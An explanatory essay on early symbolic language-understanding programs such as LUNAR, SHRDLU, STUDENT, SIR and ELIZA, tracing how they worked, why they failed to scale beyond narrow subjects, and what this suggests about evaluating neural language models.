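# Why early symbolic language-understanding programs did not scale, and what that suggests about deep learning

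## What symbolic language understanding was, and what it means to scale

Symbolic language understanding is an approach to making computers respond sensibly to ordinary sentences. People write the necessary knowledge of language and the world in advance, as explicit rules and symbols. The approach dominated research from the 1950s to the 1980s. Its programs solved algebra problems stated in English and answered questions about moon rocks. One famous program, SHRDLU, carried out instructions about toy blocks on a table. These programs could look very capable within such narrow subjects, but few performed as well when the subject, vocabulary or group of users grew.

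Answering English questions about a database seemed the safest place to start, because the task looked small enough to be feasible and useful enough to make money. In 1985 the market research firm Ovum predicted that English-language interfaces to databases would be a standard option by 1987. Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch wrote in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (1995) that people still treated these interfaces as "research or exotic systems".

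### From a question to an answer

Bill Woods developed LUNAR, a program that answered questions about moon rocks, between 1967 and 1972. Androutsopoulos and colleagues use the question "Which rock contains magnesium?" and a deliberately tiny grammar to show how a system like LUNAR worked.

The first thing such a system needs is a dictionary, which lists "which" as a determiner, "rock" and "magnesium" as nouns, and "contains" as a verb. Then comes parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of the sentence. The toy grammar does this with three rules:

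```
Sentence     →  Noun phrase + Verb phrase
Noun phrase  →  Determiner + Noun
Verb phrase  →  Verb + Noun
```

The parser groups "which rock" into a noun phrase and "contains magnesium" into a verb phrase, and the two together make a sentence. The result is a tree, and a computer cannot yet do anything with it. A further set of rules therefore translates the tree, piece by piece, into a meaning representation: a formal expression, such as a database query or a small program, that a machine can act on. "Rock" becomes a condition that some object X must meet. "Which" becomes an instruction to run through every X. The rule for verb phrases puts X between the verb and its noun, and the rule for sentences joins the parts and adds a command to print:

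```
(for_every X (is_rock X) (contains X magnesium) ; (printout X))
```

That is, go through everything that is a rock, check whether it contains magnesium, and print the ones that do.

The method is attractive because it builds the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts, so a few rules can cover many sentences. Three rules and a vocabulary of nine words can produce a hundred different questions, but only about a dozen of them make sense. The grammar also allows "Which light contains rock?", and ruling that out takes knowledge about rocks and light that rules of grammar don't supply.

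After building a meaning representation, a system may have to infer something the database does not state before it can answer. The magnesium question needs no inference if a table lists what each rock contains. *Natural language interfaces to databases* (Copestake and Sparck Jones, 1990) gives an example that does need it, the question "Who teaches Smith mathematics?" put to an imaginary university database. The database records which lecturer gives each course and which students take it, but not who teaches whom. Someone therefore has to tell the system that a lecturer teaches the students who take the lecturer's course, and that "Basic Maths" and "Algebra" both count as mathematics. With this knowledge, the system can turn the single verb "teaches" into a query that links several tables.

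Finally, the system runs the query and reports the result. Even at this step, the literal answer can be the wrong one to give. A user asked a commercial system called Loqui whether every person working on 20 projects also worked on a certain project. In strict logic the answer was yes, because nobody worked on 20 projects, but Loqui replied that there was no such person.

### Why a closed subject makes every stage easier

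In discussions of language programs, a micro-world is a small, closed subject whose objects, properties and actions can all be listed. The term comes from the AI laboratory at MIT. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request to the American defence research agency, had in mind something like a physicist's idealisation, with no friction and perfectly rigid parts. Such a model describes a "fairyland", and "almost every statement" about the things in it "would be literally false" of real things, but they thought these models indispensable. A year later, Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, described a micro-world containing blocks, wedges and pyramids, and hoped to build several and eventually "knit them together".

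LUNAR's subject was nearly of this kind. Winograd (1974) pointed out in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that NASA's database covered a great many samples but held only a few kinds of information about each. Winograd, who had written SHRDLU, described both programs as making progress on language by narrowing its subject matter.

Narrowing the subject helps at each stage. In the dictionary, most words lose most of their senses. "Course" in the university database cannot mean a golf course or a course of bricks, so nobody has to write a rule to tell these senses apart. In parsing, facts about the subject can settle structural ambiguity, where one string of words has several grammatical structures. In "List all employees in the company with a driving licence", either the employees or the company could grammatically hold the licence. The sensible reading is that the employees hold it,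 but if "a driving" is changed to "an export", the sensible reading is that the company does. A system for a single business can handle this with a line of code that allows only people to hold driving licences.

Translation into a meaning representation also gets easier, since a verb can stand for only a few relations. Inference becomes manageable because the builder can hope to write down every relevant rule, and can often treat anything missing from the database as false.

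Most of these conveniences, however, are assumptions that hold only within the closed subject. In the university example, each course has exactly one lecturer, and the interface can use that fact to reject a misreading. Many real universities have courses with two lecturers. A builder who widens the subject therefore has to withdraw assumptions that the existing rules depend on, as well as add new ones.

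### Four ways of failing to scale

A hand-built system scales if it keeps performing well, with manageable resources, as its subject matter, vocabulary and range of users expand. These are four requirements, and a system can meet some but not others.

One part of scaling is handling more words and constructions on the same subject. This is measured by coverage, the share of the sentences people actually produce that a system handles correctly. Copestake and Sparck Jones list several ways of asking their database the same thing, including "Whose courses have more than eight students?" and "Who lectures on a course that over eight students go to?" A system that accepts only the first wording can't answer the second, even though it has the necessary information. Adding dictionary entries and grammar rules can increase coverage, but it also increases ambiguity, because the additions give old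 sentences new readings. Builders could remove the unwanted readings by restricting what each word combines with, but this could also exclude good sentences. If "require" must have a human subject, the system cannot analyse "Which courses require students to take COBOL first?" Looser methods produced other errors. One program that matched key words instead of parsing was asked for the titles of employees in Los Angeles and reported the state where each employee worked, because it matched "in" to the postal code for Indiana.

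Widening the subject matter can defeat a program even when the language is simple. Minsky and Papert used the fable of the fox who flatters a crow into singing so that it drops its meat. A child can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. They argued that rewriting the story in baby sentences would not help a program, because the program lacks any notion of flattery, or the more basic notion that people say things for a purpose. They guessed that the equivalent of fewer than a million statements would orient a machine to the real world, but did not explain how they reached that number. They expected assembling the knowledge to take many years of labour.

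A system can also be hard to use for people who did not build it. Habitability is how easily people can stay within the language a system accepts while doing a task. It can be poor even when coverage looks respectable, because it depends on whether people can guess the limits. A system called Masque could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but failed if the user left out the second "bordering", which no ordinary speaker would predict. Androutsopoulos and colleagues add that users often cannot tell whether a question failed because of its wording or its subject. Some keep rephrasing a question about salaries to a system that has no salary data, while others give up on a question that would have worked with a small change of wording. The builder, who knows which wordings work, may never run into either problem.

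The last demand is portability, meaning how little work it takes to move a system to a new subject. Some of the best techniques for a single subject made systems less portable. A "semantic grammar" replaces general categories such as noun phrase with categories such as Specimen and Substance. This rules out interpretations in which rocks contain light, but it makes the grammar useless for a database of employees and salaries. The LADDER system of the late 1970s needed a different grammar for every new application. Later designs kept a general grammar and changed only the dictionary, the description of the subject and the links to the database. This helped, but installation still took a lot of work. Adding the verb "exceed" to Masque took a dozen typed replies, covering its forms, its permitted subjects and objects and its logical translation. A system called LDC-1 required the person installing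 it to list, for each new noun, every adjective and noun that might come before it, and then to define each combination. Installation could be much quicker with NLMenu, which by its designers' account took 1 to 30 hours of work per application. But its users picked their words from menus and could not type freely, so the system avoided most of the coverage problem.

### From written rules to neural networks

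Computer work on language began with machine translation in the 1950s, when researchers hoped that looking up words and rearranging them would produce decent translations. A demonstration in 1954 encouraged them, but an official American review in 1966 was discouraging. Question-answering programs such as BASEBALL and STUDENT followed in the 1960s, and the micro-world systems came around 1970. During the 1970s and 1980s, builders of knowledge-based programs tried to write in the background knowledge that earlier programs lacked. Around 1990 the field turned to statistics gathered from large collections of text. Manning's *History of Natural Language Processing* (2026), a set of Stanford lecture slides, dates the statistical era from 1993 and the neural network era from 2013. Since about 2018, neural language models have taken over most of the work once done by separate, specialised programs.

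A neural language model is a network trained on large amounts of text to predict words, and usually then trained further to follow instructions. The network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers. In training, it guesses a missing word in a stretch of text, often the next word, and an automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers to make the right word more likely. This happens billions of times. Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, explains that grammar, the connotations of words and facts about the world all help with guessing the missing word, so a network that gets better at guessing learns some of each. It does not automatically learn to be helpful. According to Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, the text that OpenAI used for GPT-3 was not enough to teach the model that an answer should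 follow a question. OpenAI got that behaviour by training the model further on tens of thousands of instructions with human-written answers, and on a second model's predictions of how people would rate a response.

So nobody writes an entry for "contains" or a rule that rocks do not contain light. Whatever does the job of those rules is spread across the network's numbers, so an engineer cannot fix a mistake by correcting a line in a file. A parser typically returns nothing when it meets an unfamiliar construction, whereas a language model returns a continuation for practically any input, whether or not the continuation is right. Moving a language model to a new subject may take no more than a description of the task or a few examples, while Masque's builders had to fill in a form for each verb.

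### Two meanings of "scale"

For neural models, "scaling" means improving a model by increasing its training data, size and computing power. Popescu-Belis credits OpenAI's team with showing, from 2018 on, that controlled increases in size bring new or better abilities. The older complaint that symbolic systems did not scale is about whether a system can handle more subjects, more wordings and more users who are new to it. Manning writes in his slides that neural networks "scale better", which fits either meaning, and people comparing the two kinds of AI often switch between them. A model that improves with every increase in size might still do badly on some subject or with some group of users, and only testing it on that subject and with those users can show whether it does.

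Symbolic programs may have needed more than bigger computers. In 1971, Minsky and Papert considered this question for theorem-proving programs, which did a presentable job on a small body of facts but ground to "an exponential stop of one sort or another" as the restrictions were lifted. They called the search for more computing power and better general methods the "power" strategy, and thought better organised knowledge was more promising.

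*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives a common diagnosis of the symbolic programs: their rules took a lot of labour to write, were brittle when people varied their wording, and struggled with ambiguity. All three may be true, but they have different consequences for deep learning. If the problem was the labour of writing rules by hand, a system that learns from text avoids it. If the programs lacked some kind of knowledge that text does not contain, more text will not help. And if testing in closed subjects made any program look better than it was, narrow tests could do the same for neural models. So the evidence on each program needs to show what failed, in which of the four ways, and why.

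## How SHRDLU understood its world of toy blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970 as his doctoral project. A person typed English sentences at a terminal, and the program typed replies and moved objects in a picture on a screen. The picture showed a table, a box, some coloured blocks and pyramids, and a simulated robot hand.

SHRDLU was a small program. Winograd's published thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), reported a vocabulary of 200 words and about 80K of memory, or 80,000 machine words. Wilks's survey of the field, *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm* (1974), put the vocabulary at about 175 words. Winograd later reported about 100K of memory and an average response time of 10 to 15 seconds per sentence in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*.

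The thesis also breaks the memory down by purpose. Apart from working space, the program took up about 67,000 machine words. The grammar and the general rules for interpreting it took 22,500. Knowledge of the subject, in which Winograd included the dictionary, took 16,500, and the data on the particular scene took 2,500. The rest was software for running the various programming languages. Winograd wrote that the programs for handling language did not depend on any special subject matter, so in principle moving SHRDLU to a new subject would have required replacing only the subject knowledge and the scene data.

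### A complete list of facts

SHRDLU stored the state of the scene as a list of short statements:

```
(IS B1 BLOCK)
(COLOR-OF B1 RED)
(SUPPORT B1 B2)
(CLEARTOP B2)
```

B1 and B2 are individual objects. The third statement means that B1 holds up B2, and the fourth means that nothing stands on B2. Whenever an object moved, a small procedure replaced the statement about its old support with one about its new support, so the list always matched the picture.

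Keeping such a list was feasible because the toy world was so simple. *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) lists the simplifications. Objects never rotate, so the position of one corner and three measurements describe each object exactly. An object rests only on whatever lies directly below its centre of gravity, so it has just one support, and a block laid across two others as a bridge counts as unsupported. The hand has no fingers and picks up an object by moving to the middle of its top and switching on a "magnet". The program decides which of two objects is bigger by adding up the three measurements of each and comparing the totals.

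Winograd wrote the robot's actions as procedures in PLANNER, a programming language designed by Carl Hewitt, in which a programmer states goals and suggests ways to reach them. To clear the top of an object, the program checks whether anything stands on it. If so, the program gets rid of that thing and checks again. To grasp an object, it first makes sure that the object is movable, then empties the hand if necessary, clears the object's top and moves the hand there. Each of these steps is a procedure that can call others. If the hand is holding B2 when the user wants it to grasp B1, the program builds up this stack of goals:

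```
(GRASP B1)
  (GET-RID-OF B2)
    (PUTON B2 TABLE1)
      (PUT B2 (453 201 0))
        (MOVEHAND (553 301 100))
```

Each line is a means of achieving the one above it. The numbers in the fourth line are the coordinates where B2's lower front corner will go, and those in the fifth are where the hand must go, the middle of B2's top. The program planned the whole sequence before it moved anything. If a step proved impossible, PLANNER returned to the most recent choice and tried another option.

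### Meanings as small programs

Winograd treated the meaning of a phrase as a program too. SHRDLU turned "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a list of PLANNER goals, which in plain English are:

```
X1 is a block
X1 is red
X1 has sides of equal length
X2 is a pyramid
X1 supports X2
```

PLANNER works down the list. It picks a block, checks that the block is red and that its sides are equal, picks a pyramid, and checks that the block supports it. When a check fails, PLANNER goes back and tries another object. The same five lines can find a cube to use in carrying out a command, determine whether such a cube exists, or test whether a particular object fits the description.

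A dictionary entry was a procedure that helped to build these lists. The entry for "cube" supplied the first and third lines. Other entries had to choose between senses, often using "semantic markers", rough categories such as "animate" or "container". If a box contains a cube, the cube is inside it, but if a stack contains a cube, the cube is part of the stack. The entry for "contain" picked the right relation by checking whether the verb's subject was marked as a container or as a construction. The markers also let SHRDLU answer no when the user asked whether the table could pick up blocks, because "pick up" required an animate subject.

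Some small words needed longer procedures. In "a big red block and a little one", the word "one" stands for "red block", which the program had to work out by looking back through the conversation. "The" usually made it look for one particular object. Early in Winograd's published dialogue, the user typed "grasp the pyramid", and SHRDLU replied that it did not understand which pyramid the user meant, since there were three. A little later it listed the blue pyramid among the contents of the box. When the user then asked what supported "the pyramid", SHRDLU took this to mean the one it had just mentioned.

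### A grammar that could consult the scene

Winograd wrote his grammar as a set of procedures instead of a list of rules, using PROGRAMMAR, a language he designed for the purpose. Separate procedures handled clauses, noun groups such as "a big red block", and other parts of a sentence.

Minsky and Papert trace the command "Pick up a big red block" through the grammar. The clause procedure finds that the first word is a verb and provisionally treats the sentence as a command. The dictionary lists "pick" as a verb that can combine with a short word such as "up". The next word is "up", and "pick up" is marked as needing an object, so the clause procedure calls the noun-group procedure. This finds "a" and skips the search for a number, because English does not allow "a next three blocks". It collects the adjectives "big" and "red", then reaches "block", which it tries first as a classifier, like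 "fire" in "fire hydrant", and then as a noun. "A" and "block" are both singular, the verb has its object, and there are no words left, so the parse is complete.

Since the grammar was a program, it could stop halfway through a sentence and call another program. When it had put together a phrase, it called the procedures for meaning to see whether the phrase made sense, and these could call PLANNER to check the facts. SHRDLU could therefore interpret and reason about part of a sentence before it had parsed the rest.

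The clearest example in the dialogue is "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The words have two possible structures. Either the pyramid is on the block and must go into the box, or it must go onto a block that is in the box. Winograd describes how SHRDLU chose:

1. The parser first puts together "the blue pyramid on the block" as a possible noun group.
2. Before reading further, it calls the procedures for meaning, which build a description of a blue pyramid supported by a block.
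3. The phrase begins with "the", so there should be a particular object that fits. PLANNER searches the database for it.
4. The search fails. According to SHRDLU's earlier answers, the blue pyramid was in the box and resting on the box itself.
5. The failure sends the parser back to the shorter phrase "the blue pyramid", which does pick out an object.
6. The parser then reads "on the block in the box" as one phrase, giving the place where the pyramid should go.

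Grammar alone could not have settled this, because the right reading depended on where the objects were at that moment, which SHRDLU could look up. If the pyramid had been standing on a block, the first search would have succeeded, and "in the box" could have been the destination.

The method depended on a complete database. A failed search showed that no such pyramid existed, because the program had a record of every object and its position. In a real playroom, a failed search might only mean that nobody had told the program about a second blue pyramid. The lookup also helped only when one reading failed. If a blue pyramid had stood on a block outside the box, with another block inside, both readings would have fitted the scene.

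SHRDLU ran the three kinds of analysis together, but it could interpret only what its grammar had first parsed. Winograd counted this among the program's main weaknesses. People, by contrast, get a clear picture from the words "skid, crash, hospital", which have no sentence structure. He compared understanding to doing a jigsaw puzzle, in which people switch freely between shape, colour and their idea of the finished picture. SHRDLU worked like someone who always tries pieces by shape and uses colour only to check the fit.

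### Pronouns

At one point the user told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and "put it into the box". "It" could mean either block. SHRDLU assumed the user meant the taller one, said so, and carried out the command. It chose among possible referents using rules of thumb about where and how recently the conversation had mentioned each one.

One of these rules took account of what the user already knew. Suppose someone asks "Is there a block on a green table?" and then "What color is it?" "It" must mean the block, since people don't normally ask for information they have just given. If the first question is instead "Is there a green block on a table?", "it" must mean the table. SHRDLU checked whether the user's previous sentence already answered the question, and if so, it looked for another referent.

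Pronouns were easier to resolve in the toy world than in ordinary conversation. *Focusing for Pronoun Resolution in English Discourse* notes that SHRDLU also required a pronoun to agree with its referent in person, number and gender. Gender didn't help with blocks, since they are all "it", but there were few blocks, and they differed only in a handful of recorded properties. Winograd gave an example his rules couldn't handle: "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" is probably the table, but if the request was for furniture polish, "it" is probably the bottle. To work this out, a listener has to know what people use tools and polish for and assume that the speaker is explaining the request. Winograd wrote that SHRDLU's rules touched "only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

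### New words and new facts

When the user began a question with "does a steeple", SHRDLU interrupted to say that it did not know the word "steeple". The user defined it as "a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid", then asked whether there were any. SHRDLU said no. The user told it to build one, and it did, after moving a red cube and two pyramids out of the way.

Nobody had programmed a method for building steeples. SHRDLU turned the definition into a description like the one for the red cube, and PLANNER could either search the scene for something that fitted it or treat each line as a goal and act to make it true. This is elegant, but the new word added no new kind of knowledge. SHRDLU already had procedures for stacks, cubes, pyramids and the colour green, and "steeple" was a name for a combination of them. It could not have learned "birthday" from a definition, because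 it had no procedures for the concepts that the definition would use.

The user could also state facts about ownership, the only subject Winograd had deliberately left out of the database. The user claimed to own all the blocks that were not red, but nothing that supported a pyramid. SHRDLU turned these claims into two procedures and used them to work out that the user did not own the box, because the box was supporting the blue pyramid. Taken literally, the second claim also means that the user would stop owning a block as soon as the robot put a pyramid on it.

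SHRDLU accepted statements about ownership but checked statements about position. When the user said there had been five blocks to the left of the box at a certain time, it replied that there had been only four and named them. It could do this because its database held every position, past and present. A program with partial information could not have ruled out that the user had seen a fifth block.

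### The chain of "why" answers

The most striking part of the dialogue is a series of questions about SHRDLU's reasons for its actions. The user had earlier told it to stack up two red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. SHRDLU later reported that it had picked up a green pyramid during this task, and the user asked why. It answered that it had done so to get rid of the pyramid. The user asked why four more times. SHRDLU's answers were, in order, to clear off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green cube, to build the stack, and "because you asked me to".

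SHRDLU read these answers off a record of its goals. Written out as a tree, the relevant part looks like this:

```
stack up the red cube, a large red block and a large green cube
  put the red cube on a large green cube
    clean off the red cube
      get rid of the green pyramid
        pick up the green pyramid
```

To answer a "why" question, the program moved one line up the tree. At the top there was no higher goal, so it gave the user's request as the reason. For a "how" question, it listed the steps directly below. It recorded a start time, a finish time and a reason for each larger action, but not for small steps such as individual hand movements. Its clock advanced whenever something moved. The recorded times let it answer questions about what it had touched before or during another action.

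These answers accurately reported how the program had arrived at its actions. SHRDLU could give them because only the robot acted in its world, and each action served one recorded goal. SHRDLU had no record of dropping anything, so when the user asked why it had dropped a certain block, it replied that it could not explain "a non-existent event". If a child had been playing with the same blocks, SHRDLU would have had no record of some events or of the child's reasons for them.

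### What the published dialogue can prove

The published dialogue, which has 44 numbered inputs, shows that a program could connect grammar, context and physical facts well enough to hold this conversation, which was new. It is better evidence than a transcript alone because Winograd explained the procedures behind the answers and said the dialogue did not rely on specially included patterns. In the same paper, he warned that a program's output can be deceptive, because its author may have picked a problem that a special trick can solve.

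The dialogue cannot show how often SHRDLU would have handled other sentences correctly. In his thesis, Winograd required that someone with no knowledge of the program be able to type any reasonable sentence within its vocabulary and expect to be understood. Testing that would take a sample of sentences from such people and a count of the failures. The dialogue is not such a sample, because Winograd's comments present it as a display of the program's features, and its user did not have to discover the program's limits by trial and error. Minsky and Papert, who were championing the work, told readers to treat it "with some skepticism". They thought the fluency was partly genuine, but that the conversation worked because the operator "stays closely within the boundaries of the system's understanding".

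Even within the 44 inputs, SHRDLU could handle one input and fail on a closely related one. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU said it didn't know. The user next told it to stack up two pyramids, and it replied "I can't". Its procedures for moving objects ruled out such a stack, but the part that answered questions had no access to those procedures and could only look for an example in the scene. Someone who saw only the second reply might reasonably have concluded that SHRDLU could also answer the question.

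Winograd also noted that the program could not handle hypothetical statements or talk about acts of speech, and that it accepted only a limited range of new information.

### The case for a tiny world

Winograd thought it impossible to study grammar apart from meaning, or meaning apart from knowledge of the world, because people use all of them at once. In one of his examples, Sam and Bill want to take some girls to the cinema, "but they didn't have any money". A reader knows that "they" means Sam and Bill because the person who invites usually pays. Winograd thought it "clearly folly" to try to give a program everything that a person knows. His solution was "picking a tiny bit of the world to talk about", in this case toy blocks, and giving SHRDLU thorough knowledge of that so that it could understand sentences about it.

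Minsky and Papert argued more generally that the best way forward in the early stages of a science is "gaining a very deep and thorough understanding of a few particular problems". They compared a micro-world to the physicist's idealised machine, which has no friction or flexible parts. An engineer's equations for such a machine may predict infinite resistance to vibration at one frequency, which is absurd. The engineer knows from experience that this result indicates a resonance near that frequency in the real machine. The engineer then adds some damping to the model and studies that frequency more closely. The idealised model is useful because the engineer knows how it is false and can correct it step by step.

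The philosopher John Haugeland rejected the comparison between the blocks world and a frictionless wheel in a 1985 passage that *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding (2023)* quotes. A frictionless wheel is a good approximation to a real one because the differences are small and can be identified from theory. The blocks world, he wrote, approximates a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". He thought SHRDLU performed so smoothly because Winograd had removed from its world everything that might require real understanding.

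Minsky and Papert's comparison fits the geometry of the blocks world better than it fits the conversation. Allowing blocks to rotate or form bridges would complicate the calculations, but the program would still be calculating where things are and what holds them up. However, if the world contained unrecorded objects, a failed search would no longer prove that something does not exist, and if other agents acted for their own reasons, the goal tree would no longer explain everything that had happened. SHRDLU's most impressive answers depended on ruling out both possibilities, and there is no obvious small correction that would allow for them.

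### Wilks's criticisms, and his reply

Yorick Wilks, who also worked on language programs, thought SHRDLU was good research. He attributed its enormous impact to the state of the field before it. AI programs had accepted only short, stereotyped sentences, while linguists' systems had left out inference and knowledge of the world, so even a limited combination of the two approaches was a big advance. But in 1974 he found the reaction so far "wholly uncritical", although Winograd had already stopped work on the program and started another on different principles. Wilks therefore set out the criticisms that could be made.

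Wilks criticised SHRDLU's definition of "pick up", a procedure that called two others, one for grasping an object and one for raising the hand. He pointed out that it is no help with "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train", and argued that Winograd had defined one use of the verb without capturing its sense. Winograd could have answered that a word's procedure was free to examine its context. He noted that in SHRDLU's world "pick up" could also mean "put away", as in "pick up all of your toys". But that adds a second procedure for a second kind of act, and the traveller's bags would need a third. The sentence about the bags is also a report to a listener who was not there and has nothing to carry out. This weakens the claim that only the subject knowledge would need replacing, because a new subject would also require someone to write new procedures for familiar verbs.

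Wilks also noted that "block" had only one sense in SHRDLU. He doubted that the program's markers and rules could have worked if the word had also meant an obstruction or a mental inhibition. In a revised version of the survey, *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the A.I. Paradigm* (Wilks, 1976), he added that "contain" seemed to be the only clearly ambiguous word in the system, although words with several senses had been the main problem in machine translation.

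That is a little unfair. Besides the two uses of "pick up", SHRDLU recognised two senses of "on top of", directly on a surface or anywhere above it, and it asked the user to choose when it could not decide. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World (2025)* also goes too far in describing SHRDLU as unable to generalise to ambiguous language, since the sentence about the blue pyramid is ambiguous and the program handled it. But Wilks's main point still holds. SHRDLU's ambiguous words had about two senses, both to do with how blocks were arranged, and a simple test, such as checking whether an object is a box or a stack, could often tell them apart. Working out whether "lock" in "put the key in the lock" means a door lock or a canal lock is much harder.

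Wilks's deepest criticism was that the blocks world is logically closed, meaning that whatever follows from its rules must happen. His counterexample was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." Readers are sure that it was women who fell, but this doesn't follow from any law. They rely on a generalisation such as "things shot at and hurt tend to fall", which has exceptions. SHRDLU's facts and procedures either applied or didn't, and Wilks thought the common-sense world mostly didn't work that way.

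He then replied on Winograd's behalf that nobody had shown that SHRDLU's structures could not accommodate these features of language. Even if they couldn't, he said, the work would still matter for its control structure, or how the parts of the program directed one another, and for showing that one program could use knowledge of language and knowledge of the world together.

The blue pyramid example shows that the demonstration was real, but it is less clear that the control structure would have worked for a wider subject. The parser could rely on the database because it gave definite answers, since either there was a blue pyramid on a block or there wasn't. In the sentence about the soldiers and the women, a check could show only that one reading was more likely than another. SHRDLU did have rules of thumb for ranking the possible referents of a pronoun, and it could ask the user when those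 rules failed. But a parser that has to weigh likelihoods at every phrase needs a way to compare whole readings of a sentence and keep several open, and a larger dictionary would not have provided that.

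## Sample dialogues as evidence: STUDENT, SIR, ELIZA and the missing failures

SHRDLU's published dialogue doesn't show how often the program would have handled other sentences correctly. The same question arises for STUDENT, SIR and ELIZA, which were written at MIT a few years earlier, but it is easier to answer because their methods were simple enough for a reader to work out where they would fail.

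### STUDENT: phrases as variables

Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra problems stated in English. In one problem, Tom's customers number twice the square of 20 per cent of his advertisements, he runs 45 advertisements, and the question is how many customers he gets. Bobrow (1964), in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, traced the problem through the program:

1. STUDENT made some fixed substitutions. "Twice" became "2 times", and "per cent" became the single word "percent".
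2. It looked up each word in a dictionary and labelled the ones it needed. "Times", "square", "percent" and "of" were operators, which stand for arithmetic, and "what" was a question word.
3. It cut the problem into simple sentences by matching patterns. One pattern was "if", then any words, then a comma and a question word. This pattern and a similar one for "and" left two statements and a question.
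4. It turned each simple sentence into an equation. "Is" became an equals sign, "20 percent" became 0.2, and "of" after a number became a multiplication sign. Any words left over between operators became the name of a variable.

The result was three equations:

```
(number of customers Tom gets) = 2 × (0.2 × (number of advertisements he runs))²
(number of advertisements he runs) = 45
X = (number of customers Tom gets)
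```

Twenty per cent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162, which is the answer STUDENT printed.

The program never used the meaning of "customers" or "advertisements". It treated each long phrase as a variable name, like x or y in a textbook, and phrases that differed at all counted as separate variables. Winograd pointed out that if a problem later asked how many people buy things from Tom, STUDENT could not connect "buy" with "customers".

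People often vary their phrases, so this rule alone would have left many problems unsolvable. Bobrow gave STUDENT fallbacks. It could treat a short phrase as another name for a longer phrase that contained it, or look up stored facts, such as "distance equals speed times time". If these failed, it tried stock rephrasings, and as a last resort it asked the user for more information.

In one problem that needed the fallbacks, a car travels 15 miles per gallon, Boston and New York are 250 miles apart, and the question is how much gas a trip between them uses. STUDENT found a stored equation linking distance, gas consumption and gallons used. It matched "distance" to "distance between Boston and New York", matched the other two terms in the same way, and answered 16.66 gallons. Charniak (1968), in *CARPS, a Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems*, pointed out that STUDENT would have given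 the same answer if the question had been about a trip between Paris and Peking. The short phrases would still have matched, and the program never compared the cities.

Charniak had modelled his program, CARPS, on STUDENT, but even the small step from algebra to calculus required a new design. Nearly every simple sentence in STUDENT's algebra problems gave one complete equation, and the program could store information only as equations. "A ship is traveling east" gives no equation, so Charniak had to add a separate record of the facts about each object.

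Bobrow openly described STUDENT's errors. The program always treated "times" as multiplication, so it would turn "the number of times I went to the movies" into a product of two quantities. It would also split a sentence about Tom's apples, bananas and pears at the last comma and treat "4 pears" as a separate statement. Bobrow thought some faults needed only minor changes, while others needed a much more sophisticated grammar. He also reported that STUDENT could not solve most textbook problems as written, though he could usually find a paraphrase that it could solve. The solved problems are therefore weak evidence of STUDENT's coverage, because Bobrow chose the paraphrases knowing which wordings the program accepted.

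According to Winograd, STUDENT caused a lot of excitement, and one of Bobrow's examples helps explain why. He gave it a well-known puzzle in which Mary is 24, twice as old as Ann was when Mary was as old as Ann is now, and the solver has to find Ann's age, which is 18. A graduate student took more than five minutes, and STUDENT took less than one. But Bobrow had supplied the trick, which is to replace "was when" with "was K years ago" and start a new sentence with "K years ago". Once the student knew the trick, he too could set up the equations much faster. The difference in their times is therefore evidence that the trick was useful, but little evidence of which of them understood more about ages.

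Bobrow's claim was narrower than the excitement might suggest. By his definition, a program understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences from that subset and answers questions based on the information in them. He could therefore reasonably conclude that STUDENT showed "understanding" machines were possible "within its narrow field of competence". But a reader who did not have the definition in mind could easily take "understanding" to mean much more.

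### SIR: chains of stored relations

Bertram Raphael's SIR, short for Semantic Information Retrieval, answered questions using facts that the user typed in. It recognised only about a dozen sentence patterns, such as "A — is a —". From four short sentences it could store these links:

```
nostril    is part of     nose
nose       is part of     person
professor  is a kind of   teacher
teacher    is a kind of   person
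```

If the user then asked whether a nostril is part of a professor, SIR answered yes. It reached this answer by combining links from several sentences. A professor is a teacher and therefore a person, a person has a nose, and a nose has a nostril.

This was real inference, and SIR could carry it through many links, but it had only a few relations to link with, including ownership, being part of something and being to the left of something. Winograd noted that special parts of the program had to handle any answer that combined different relations. Each new relation could therefore require extra programming for its interactions with the old ones.

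SIR also had no information about noses or teachers beyond what the user had typed, so it would have worked just as well with invented words. It stored only names listed under other names, but a person who reads the exchange about the professor thinks of a face and may naturally assume that the program represented something similar.

*SIR* (Raphael, 1964) opens with a sample conversation that shows some of these limits. The user wanted to know how many fingers John has. SIR rejected "Each person has two hands" as ambiguous, since "has" can mean owning something or having it as a part, but accepted "There are two hands on each person". It then needed to be told that John is a boy, and it prompted the user for the number of fingers on a hand. With these facts, it multiplied correctly and answered 10. When the user asked who was president of the United States, SIR replied that it did not recognise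 the form of the sentence.

These refusals make the conversation better evidence than an unbroken run of successes would be. Still, Raphael made a large claim based on SIR's conversational ability, calling it more "intelligent" than any other question-answering system of the time. He proposed counting a computer as able to understand if it can remember what people tell it, answer questions, and respond in ways that "a human observer considers reasonable".

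### ELIZA: reasonable replies without analysis

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA showed how little a program needs to seem reasonable to an observer. According to Winograd, Weizenbaum asked how a program could convince a person that it was holding an intelligent conversation while analysing the language as little as possible. Weizenbaum's solution was to have the program imitate a psychiatrist.

ELIZA matched the user's input against key words and patterns. If the user typed "I am very lonely", it found "I am" followed by other words and produced "How long have you been very lonely", which seems attentive. But if the user typed "I am therefore I think", the same rule produced "How long have you been therefore you think". The program copied the words after "I am" into a fixed question, changing "I" to "you", without checking whether they described a condition a person can be in.

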